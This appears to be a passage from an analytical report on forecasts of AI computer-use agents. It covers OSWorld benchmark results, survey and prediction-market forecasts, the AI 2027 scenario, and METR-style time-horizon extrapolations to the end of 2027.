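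The median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first published the result as 66.3%, but its review of the survey now gives 72.6%. The correction raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to 13. In the ability units used earlier, respondents expected a gain of 1.5, and the best systems gained 2.1.

Among respondents who explained their forecasts, those who expected high scores tended to see OSWorld's difficulties as engineering problems that more research time would solve. Those who expected low scores thought the tasks required understanding images as well as text, which was hard for language models. Epoch AI thinks the second group overrated this obstacle, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface, though few people knew that at the time. Agents' clicking also improved quickly once developers paired general models with small grounding models, which is the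 kind of engineering fix the optimists had in mind.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Of the 127 valid ranges for OSWorld, 85.8% contained it, so as a group the respondents weren't overconfident. But Epoch AI may have calculated that figure before the correction.

AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet the group still underestimated progress on OSWorld. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on the survey's benchmark questions than those who expected them later.

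Forecasts for the same question on two prediction platforms were higher. The table gives each platform's central forecast. The February figure for Manifold is an estimate based on the probabilities its traders gave to ranges of scores.

| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | Central forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Digest survey | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | 352 on this question | 60% |
| Manifold | 12 Feb 2025 | 9 | about 74% |
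| Metaculus | Feb 2025 | 10 | 70.8% |
| Metaculus | Jun 2025 | 11 | 72.3% |
| Result | 31 Dec 2025 | | 72.6% |

Six months ahead, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) came within one percentage point of the result. Its forecasters were much less certain than this suggests, since the middle half of their combined June forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* gave a 37% chance to scores above 80%.

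The platforms' forecasters also had newer information, because OpenAI released Operator, an agent that scored 38%, just after the survey closed. With so few people on each platform, it's hard to tell whether they were more skilled than the survey's respondents or just better informed.

### What the result included

The 72.6% came from Simular's Agent S3, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. *The machine that learned to click* dates Simular's announcement to 16 December 2025 and quotes the company's chief executive, who presented the score as evidence that AI could use a computer reliably. The score beat the human testers' 72.36% by less than one task out of 361.

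It isn't clear that this result should have counted. Manifold copied the survey's rules, which allowed any harness but barred systems that used the benchmark's own grading to pick their best attempt. One trader argued that Simular's method was allowed, which seems right because the judge model chooses without seeing the grades.

But the rules also required the computation to cost no more than a person's wages for the same task. Ten attempts with GPT-5 alone cost at least $7.30, which would pay someone earning $50 an hour for almost nine minutes, while the median task took the testers two minutes. On a strict reading, the 72.6% result probably broke this rule, and the market should have settled on 60% to 70% instead of 70% to 80%.

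The benchmark had also changed. Eli Lifland, who was responsible for settling the survey's questions, wrote on Manifold in 2025 that he wanted to use a score on the original OSWorld, or the best available estimate of one. By then, OSWorld's maintainers had moved their leaderboard to the repaired version, and the 72.6% is a score on that version.

In the four before-and-after comparisons described earlier, scores were 1.07 times as high on the repaired version on average, and 1.17 times as high for GTA1, which gained the most. Dividing the end-of-2025 scores by those factors gives a rough estimate of what the same systems would have scored on the version the forecasters had in mind.

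| Best verified result at the end of 2025 | Repaired OSWorld | Estimate for original OSWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-part system, ten attempts | 72.6% | 62–68% |
| Multi-part system, one attempt | 67.1% | 57–63% |
| Single model in a plain harness | 62.9% | 54–59% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison for the survey, because the 24.5% that respondents started from also came from a model in a special harness. The row's range includes their median forecast of 60%. On this reading, the survey was almost exactly right about agents' progress, and most of its 13-point error came from the repairs and the repeated attempts. The Metaculus forecast would have been about ten points too high.

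These adjustments are rough, because they rest on only four agents and at least one other, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained more on the repaired version. The question also asked for the best score by almost any method, so a forecaster who expected developers to find new ways to raise the score deserves credit for that. Still, two errors in a forecast can cancel out, so the close match on Metaculus is weak evidence that its forecasters understood what would drive progress.

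### The schedule in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. It predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025 and that Agent-1, a fictional model trained in late 2025 and released in early 2026, would score 80%.

In mid-July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) compared the predicted 65% with the best score at the time, 45.2%, and suggested that reaching it might take twice as long as predicted. A co-author of the scenario replied that "mid 2025" meant the end of August. By the same convention, the scenario predicted 80% privately by the end of December 2025 and publicly by the end of April 2026.

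Another reader expected OSWorld scores to level off at around 70%, because websites kept changing while the checking scripts stayed the same. This was a reasonable forecast for a benchmark that nobody maintained, but XLANG Lab released a repaired version about two weeks later. By 4 August, the best score was 60.8%, a jump that a trend line drawn in July would have missed. GTA1, which had scored 45.2% on the original version, scored 53.1% on the repaired one, so the new version could account for about half of the rise from 45.2% to 60.8%.

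Agents reached the predicted 65% later than forecast. On 3 October, Agent S3 scored 69.9% with ten attempts per task, and in December it averaged 66.0% with a single attempt. Measured from the forecast's publication, progress towards 65% was about 80% as fast as predicted if repeated attempts count, and about 60% as fast if they don't.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) argued in October that the forecast was only about a month late. A reader objected that the scenario meant the original OSWorld, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28%, compared with about 36% on the repaired version. The post's author replied that Operator's score had fallen from 38% to 31%. Both sets of figures are correct, so the change in a single agent's score is a poor measure of how much easier the test became.

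Holo3 reached the public forecast of 80% ten days before the deadline, scoring 80.4% on the repaired benchmark on 20 April 2026. However, Holo3 is a small model specialized for computer use, whereas Agent-1 was supposed to be a leading general model, especially good at AI research. Among general models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was close behind at 79.6% that month, according to gentic.news, a site that collects benchmark results. Published scores can't be used to check whether any company had a model like Agent-1 in December 2025, as the scenario imagined.

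*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, concludes that measurable progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. This figure combines benchmarks with company revenue, computing power and other measures, and a different averaging method gives 75%. The post discusses programming benchmarks at length but not OSWorld, where progress toward the predicted milestones was within that range or faster.

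The authors judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Their scenario described the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and not widely used. They considered this broadly accurate, though they thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than expected.

### The dispute over reliable agents

Forecasters have disagreed more about when agents will be dependable enough for real work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025 that he had expected agents to be somewhat better at computer use by then. He called the shortfall a "temporary lapse" and the problem "well on track to be solved".

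According to TubeGraph's summary of another interview that year, Douglas expected general agents to fill in forms and navigate the internet reliably within a year. He thought it "near guaranteed" that they would be performing many tasks in browsers by the end of 2026.

Bricken argued more broadly on the podcast that data on office work is so valuable and so easy to collect that AI would automate that work within five years even if the underlying technology stopped improving. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped.

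Patel also doubted that reliable computer-use agents would arrive within the next year. A summary of *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* gives three reasons:

- Long tasks slow progress, since an agent has to work for a long time before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.
- Developers have no large collection of recorded computer use to train on, comparable to the text that language models learn from.
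- Even algorithmic ideas that look simple in hindsight take a long time to get working.

His example of a reliable agent was one that could do someone's taxes from start to finish. According to Web Directions, he put the chance of this by 2028 at 50%.

These reasons reflected a more general doubt about whether models can learn on the job. Patel compared their situation to learning the saxophone from someone else's written notes. He had seen Claude Code undo an optimization they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. An office agent would have the same problem if it forgot why a supplier needs special treatment.

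As of December 2026, the modest form of Douglas's forecast about browsers has come true. Agents can perform many tasks in browsers, and Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of Browser Use's 100 live web tasks. But an agent that fails one task in five isn't reliable enough to work in a company's accounts unsupervised. Agents are further from that standard on long desktop tasks, where Claude Fable 5.1 finished 41.7% of OSWorld 2.0.

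Patel's doubts that agents could finish a whole piece of work without help have therefore held up so far, although the date he gave for tax preparation is still more than a year away. The evidence for his reasons is mixed. Long tasks make training much more expensive, as the earlier estimates of machine time showed. But the lack of recorded computer use has been less of an obstacle than he expected, at least on short tasks. Developers had models generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, and the best OSWorld score doubled from 45% to 90% in the year after his essay.

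Much of the disagreement depends on what "reliable" means, and none of these forecasts included a success rate. Douglas was right if it means completing most ordinary browser tasks. But no published result on realistic desktop work comes close to the stricter standard of a 90% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

Willison's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* reports that Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected useful agents to take about a decade from October 2025. He set an even higher standard for agents, since he meant something a company could use like an employee or intern. The results of 2026 can't refute that forecast, but an agent that starts every task without remembering the last one still falls short of his description.

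### Forecasts made in 2026

Newer surveys have covered computer use less. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey with AI Digest, open until 25 January 2026. The announcement mentions benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, but no question about computer use.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, whom it calls superforecasters. The highlights of *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from a survey in April and May, include no computer-use question either. The closest question asked how long a software task, measured in an expert's working time, an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Models had reached 1.5 hours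 when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the panel expected over eight months had already happened.

The panel was much more cautious about AI that could replace skilled office workers. Such AI would have to outperform the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, their median date was 2050. This standard is far higher than reliable form-filling, so the forecast doesn't imply that the experts expected ordinary computer-use agents to take decades.

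A Manifold market about OSWorld itself, *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?*, was too small and too badly designed to be informative. Its two traders could bet on which of the four quarters of 2026 a model would reach 95% in, but not that no model would reach it that year. The highest verified score in the record above is 90.2%, from July, so all four answers will probably be wrong.

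### Scores and usefulness

Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey supports the common view that benchmark scores are easier to forecast than AI's effects on the world. The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, about 7 points too high on a programming test, and too low on OSWorld and on a cybersecurity test. But respondents expected the combined annual revenue of leading AI companies to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the true revenue, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks.

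The review quotes Patel's remark that models become "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", meaning more slowly than their scores suggest. But if revenue measures usefulness, even people who expected rapid progress underestimated how quickly models would become useful. Revenue covers every product these companies sell, though, so it could grow quickly without anyone trusting an agent to work alone.

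*AI 2027* also predicted the usefulness of agents better than the lesson implies. Its authors judged its description of unreliable, little-used agents to be correct, but the 65% score it predicted for the same period came late. This isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of forecast, though, because a loose description is easier to satisfy than a number with a deadline.

There are also fewer independent cases than forecasts. AI Digest, Metaculus and Manifold all asked about the same score, and *AI 2027* forecast scores on the same benchmark for two more dates. A single repair to the benchmark or a new harness could make all of them wrong in the same direction. They span about 16 months of progress on short tasks, and their errors range from almost zero to 13 points. None of the forecasts covered how often an unattended agent would finish a real job correctly by a given date, so forecasts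 of that outcome have no comparable track record.

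## What follows if the trends continue without the one-time gains?

A forecaster can extrapolate past results in at least three ways: by drawing a straight line through the scores, fitting an S-curve to them, or tracking the length of task that agents can finish. The first two work badly for OSWorld now that its scores are close to the ceiling. The third still works, but it relies on an assumption that the computer-use data only partly support.

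### Straight lines and S-curves

The best verified single-model score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 43.9% in late July 2025 to the 86.0% that Yutori lists for 1 August 2026, a gain of about 3.5 points a month. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early December 2026 and 146% by the end of 2027.

An S-curve avoids impossible scores, but the forecaster has to choose the ceiling. An S-curve through the same two scores predicts about 99% at the end of 2027 if agents can pass every task, but 91% if faulty tasks put the ceiling there. The eight-point difference comes only from the number of faulty tasks. Neither forecast shows how agents will do on longer work, because an agent could become far better at two-hour tasks while its score on two-minute tasks hardly moved.

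OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room, but its comparable scores cover only a few months, too short a period for fitting any curve.

### METR's time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It has no upper limit, so it can keep rising as long as someone can supply longer tasks. METR first measured it on software work, where it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

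In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of task, including computer use, with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the agent's horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 50% of tasks that match its horizon in length, 35% of tasks twice as long, and 23% of tasks four times as long.

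This is the ability formula used throughout, with β log₂ h as the agent's ability and β log₂ t as the task's difficulty. Raising ability by one unit therefore doubles the horizon 1.67 times, which roughly triples it.

Where METR had results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, it could estimate h and β together. For OSWorld it had only overall scores, so it assumed that β was about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. It then searched for the horizon that reproduced each score. It also lengthened the human times to allow for the tasks that human testers failed.

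The horizons for software, mathematics and science questions ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. In March 2025, the gap was about fiftyfold, so a software horizon of around 100 minutes implies a computer-use horizon of about two minutes.

METR described computer use as roughly two years behind the other domains. If the lag stays the same, agents should reach a 100-minute horizon around March 2027.

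METR considered its OSWorld estimate especially uncertain, because it couldn't measure the slope and had no similar benchmark to check the result against. When it tried the same shortcut on its software tasks, where it had full data, the horizons were usually within 25% of the proper estimates and always within a factor of two. But on a programming benchmark with a steeper true slope, the shortcut overstated the growth. METR also couldn't tell whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate.

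### The forecast and the results

From two minutes in March 2025, the horizon would grow to about 9 minutes by June 2026 if it doubled every seven months, or about 27 minutes if it doubled every four. In the launch results of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6% of the tasks, which had a median length of 96 minutes. METR's formula puts the model's horizon 2.25 doublings below that median, at about 20 minutes. This falls between the two predictions and implies a doubling time of about four and a half months.

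This estimate is crude because it treats every task as 96 minutes long, although the tasks range from minutes to six hours. *OSWORLD 2.0* divides them into five bands by how long they take a person. Using a representative time for each band, from 25 minutes for the shortest to 220 for the longest, lowers the estimate of Opus 4.8's horizon to about 15 minutes.

The assumed slope matters even more. With the single median length, β = 0.3 would give a horizon of 4 minutes and β = 1 would give 38 minutes. The starting point is also uncertain, because a gap of 40 to 100 times could put it at 1 to 2.5 minutes.

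The older benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, provides a separate check with much shorter tasks, which take a median of two minutes. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on it, and the same formula converts that score to a horizon of 13 minutes, or 18 with METR's adjustment for human failures. Estimates from two-minute and 96-minute tasks could easily have differed by a factor of ten, so their agreement is good evidence that the method is roughly right for Opus 4.8.

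It works less well for some other models. Qwen 3.7 Plus's score on short tasks implies a horizon of 6 to 9 minutes, but its score on long tasks implies less than 2 minutes. A model trained heavily on short desktop tasks may not have a single horizon that fits both scores.

The next table repeats the calculation for newer models. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 come from Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard. Meta reported the score for its Muse Spark 1.3, as listed by Steel.dev.

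| Agent | Binary completion | 50% horizon from the median task | 50% horizon from the five bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 31 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 39 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 40 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, modified tasks | 41.7% | 65 minutes | 55 minutes |
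| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 74 minutes | 63 minutes |

Opus 5's lower result is the safest to use, for the reasons given earlier. It implies a horizon of 31 to 39 minutes in late July 2026. A four-month doubling time predicts 32 minutes for that date and a seven-month doubling time predicts 10, so the four-month forecast has been more accurate so far. Test conditions also still make a large difference, since Snorkel AI lists Muse Spark at 39.3%, seven points above Meta's own figure.

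The formula doesn't give valid horizons for partial scores. For example, it would convert Opus 5's partial score of 68.3% into a horizon of almost four hours. The formula therefore can't be used for GPT-6 Astra (72.6%) or Google's Gemini 4 Argon (69.2%), because Steel.dev lists only partial scores for them.

### How success falls with length

METR's formula is not the only way to connect success with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls by half with every additional horizon's worth of work:

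p = 0.5^(t/h)

One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task contains many steps, and an agent that can't recover from mistakes fails if any step goes wrong. For the same reason, an agent that can finish one day's work may not be able to finish two. In this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has only a 25% chance of completing both days'.

Ord found that this simpler curve fitted METR's results on software tasks about as well as METR's own curve did. He left open whether it would apply to other kinds of task.

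The bands in *OSWORLD 2.0* allow a rough test of the models. The last two columns of the table show what each model predicts when fitted to Claude Opus 4.7's overall completion rate of 13.9%.

| Human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | METR's formula | Ord's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 28% | 45% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 15% | 13% |
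| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% | 3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 8% | 1% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 6% | Below 1% |

Longer tasks are harder, and none of the four AI models in the published breakdown finished a task of 163 minutes or more. But the success rate in Ord's model falls too steeply as tasks get longer. Opus 4.7 finished five of the 25 shortest tasks, where Ord's model predicts about 11, and four of the 24 tasks between 90 and 137 minutes, where it predicts fewer than one.

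Ord anticipated that average scores could fall more slowly than his curve if some tasks are harder per minute than others, even when each task has a constant failure rate. The misfit makes his formula a poor guide to average scores on this benchmark, but it doesn't disprove his explanation of why agents fail.

METR's formula does better, partly because its assumed slope turns out to be reasonable. Taken together, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 finished 20.7% of tasks under 90 minutes and 8.1% of longer ones, which gives a slope of about 0.56. The uncertainty range is roughly 0.1 to 1.0, so this result only weakly supports the assumed slope.

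The shape is less encouraging, because success barely changes up to 137 minutes of human time and then drops sharply. Over the first three bands, the slope is only about 0.16. METR leaves out benchmarks on which most models have a slope below 0.25, because human time then predicts difficulty too poorly. But each model has only four to six successes in each of these bands, so the flat stretch could be due to chance.

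No agent in the table finished half of the tasks even in the shortest band, so the agents' 50% horizons come from extending the curve to tasks shorter than most of those in the benchmark.

### Short tasks that agents find hard

A more direct objection to the method is that only 11.1% of the shortest tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* were easy for agents. Length was a better guide to difficulty for the longest tasks. The average partial score of five models was below 30% on 76.3% of tasks that took people more than two hours, compared with 57.4% of medium-length tasks and 44.4% of short ones.

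*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that agents take more steps on tasks that take humans longer, but that their success depends only partly on task length. If so, METR's trends for software would carry over only partially to computer use, and progress would also depend on abilities that have little to do with task length.

Including the weakest models makes this mismatch look larger. On the six tasks where the screen keeps changing, Sonnet 4.6, Qwen and MiniMax had partial scores of 0% to 6.4%, which lowers the five-model average. GPT-5.5 finished three of the six and Opus 4.7 finished two, both well above their overall rates. However, one of GPT-5.5's successes was the dinosaur game it played with a script. For the best agents, moving screens look like a smaller obstacle than the average suggests.

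A single number per task may describe difficulty well, even if human time is an imperfect measure of it. The *OSWORLD 2.0* page of Stanford's AIMS Lab reports a statistical model that gives each agent one ability value and each task one difficulty value, with an adjustment for test settings. The lab fitted the model to most of the 1,835 recorded results and tested it on the rest. When comparing one success with one failure, the model gave the success the higher probability 93.7% of the time.

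That is good support for subtracting difficulty from ability, though part of the accuracy must come from tasks that almost every agent fails. It doesn't show that human time is the right measure of difficulty. A forecaster could instead track the ability values, which would fit the results better but wouldn't measure how long a task an agent can handle.

### Is every doubling worth the same?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AI models by estimating the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time tasks take humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it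 needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures. The advantage came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to be sure of.

This criticism matters a great deal for computer use because agents' estimated horizon has just risen from about 2 minutes to between 30 and 40 minutes. If computer tasks have the same flat region as software tasks, agents may have already covered the easy part of the scale, and the next tenfold increase will take longer. Nobody has tested this. The results above hint at a flat region for computer tasks too, but at around 45 to 137 minutes, in which case the next increase would be easier.

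Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal increases in minutes mean equal increases in ability, but they don't dispute that progress on METR's software tasks has been exponential. When they plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them to minutes, the rescaled chart was almost identical to METR's.

Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, how long a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI would succeed at it. Jonas Moss argued the same year that METR's data aren't enough to tell different growth paths apart and that its 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

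According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to self-contained tasks that would take someone new to the project two hours, and agents do worse on messier work. It doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours or do whatever an experienced employee does in that time.

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks on average, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks fell into each group could rely on such an agent much more than the average suggests.

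METR fits an exponential trend to horizons because straight lines fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much worse. It didn't use a logistic curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would have greatly changed the curve's ceiling. Any forecast that computer-use horizons will level off by a particular date has the same problem.

### Growth without the one-time gains

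Between March 2025 and late July 2026, the horizon for computer use grew from about 2 minutes to 31–39 minutes. Some of this growth came from the one-time gains measured in earlier sections. The next table shows those gains as doublings of the horizon.

| Part of the growth | Doublings |
| --- | --- |
| Total growth | 4.0 to 4.3 |
| Repairs to OSWorld | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Batched actions | 0.2 |
| More accurate clicking | 0.8 to 1.7 |
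| Remainder | 1.7 to 3.1 |

Repairs count because the starting point came from the original OSWorld, whose faults lowered agents' scores. The batching figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8's 20.6% with batching to its 18.5% when it took one action at a time. The clicking figure is based on the assumption that more accurate clicking added between half a unit and one unit of ability. The upper value was used earlier for the Claude models, and the lower one allows for the clicking skill that agents already had in early 2025.

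The remaining growth corresponds to a doubling every 5 to 9 months. With the same allowance for clicking subtracted, the Claude models gained 0.8 to 1.2 units of ability a year on OSWorld-Verified, which is a doubling every 6 to 9 months. The two estimates aren't fully independent because both use this allowance, which is also their least certain part.

### Three scenarios to the end of 2027

All three scenarios start from Opus 5's horizon of 31 to 39 minutes in late July 2026 and run for 17 months. They use METR's slope of 0.6 to convert ability into task length. They also assume that developers keep reporting scores at or near maximum effort, so there is no separate allowance for inference compute.

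METR's formula estimates the 80% horizon by dividing the 50% horizon by about five, and Ord's model divides it by about three. The table uses the larger divisor for the low end of each range and the smaller one for the high end. For comparison, METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons on software tasks at 59 minutes for 50% and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about four.

| Scenario | Gain in ability per year | Doubling time | 50% horizon, end of 2027 | 80% horizon, end of 2027 | OSWorld 2.0 binary completion |
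| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL returns flatten | 0.4 to 0.8 | 9 to 18 months | 1 to 2.4 hours | 12 to 46 minutes | 45% to 59% |
| All drivers continue | 0.8 to 1.2 | 6 to 9 months | 2 to 5 hours | 23 to 90 minutes | 59% to 72% |
| One-time gains keep recurring | 1.4 to 1.8 | 4 to 5 months | 5.5 to 12 hours | 1 to 4 hours | 78% to 85% |

In the scenario where all drivers continue, RL compute, base models and inference compute keep contributing as much to progress as they have since early 2025, but developers find no new improvement as large as accurate clicking. Agents still wouldn't be 80% reliable on the median OSWorld 2.0 task by the end of 2027. Their 50% horizon would reach an eight-hour working day between spring 2028 and summer 2029.

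In the scenario where RL returns flatten, more RL compute stops helping, perhaps because developers can't build enough long tasks with accurate checks. The scenario subtracts 0.4 units a year, which Ord's earlier work on RL estimated as the gain when RL compute grows fourfold a year. This may be too little, because RL compute grew much faster than that for part of the period used to estimate the 0.8 to 1.2 units. RL could therefore have contributed more of that gain, and losing it would leave less progress than the table shows.

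The third scenario assumes that growth continues at its past pace, including the one-time gains. This requires developers to keep finding weaknesses that they can correct quickly. Good candidates on long tasks include stopping too early and failing to notice new messages. But the benchmark might not be able to measure such fast progress, because its longest task takes a person six hours. METR already has this problem with software tasks, and calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

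The middle scenario follows most directly from the measured drivers. There is some reason to expect more progress than that, because one-time gains have arrived every few months since 2024 and OSWorld 2.0 is new enough for developers to find easy improvements. A forecast that assumes only some of these gains will recur would fall between the second and third rows.

If Opus 5's higher result is the correct starting point, every horizon in the table roughly doubles. If difficulty rises faster with task length beyond 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found for software, the same gain in ability adds less to the horizon. With a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, the middle scenario would multiply the horizon by two to three over the 17 months, compared with four to seven in the table. A three-month delay in releasing new models would lower the middle scenario's horizon by 20% to 30%.

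Long runs of unattended tasks need a 99% success rate, which is much further away in every scenario. Ord calculates that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant, and it is about a two-hundredth under METR's formula. In the middle scenario, the 99% horizon at the end of 2027 would therefore be somewhere between half a minute and four minutes of human working time.

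These figures extrapolate both formulas well beyond their data. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord also estimates that, with a seven-month doubling time, agents would reach 80% reliability at a given task length about a year after they reach 50%, and 99% about four years after they reach 50%.

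The scenarios diverge well before the end of 2027. By the end of June 2027, the best binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 should be 40% to 49% if RL returns flatten, 49% to 58% if all drivers continue, and 63% to 70% if one-time gains keep recurring. A single run on 108 tasks has a standard error of almost five points, so one score could distinguish the first scenario from the third but probably not from the second. The score would also have to come from the same benchmark release as Opus 5's 31.4%.
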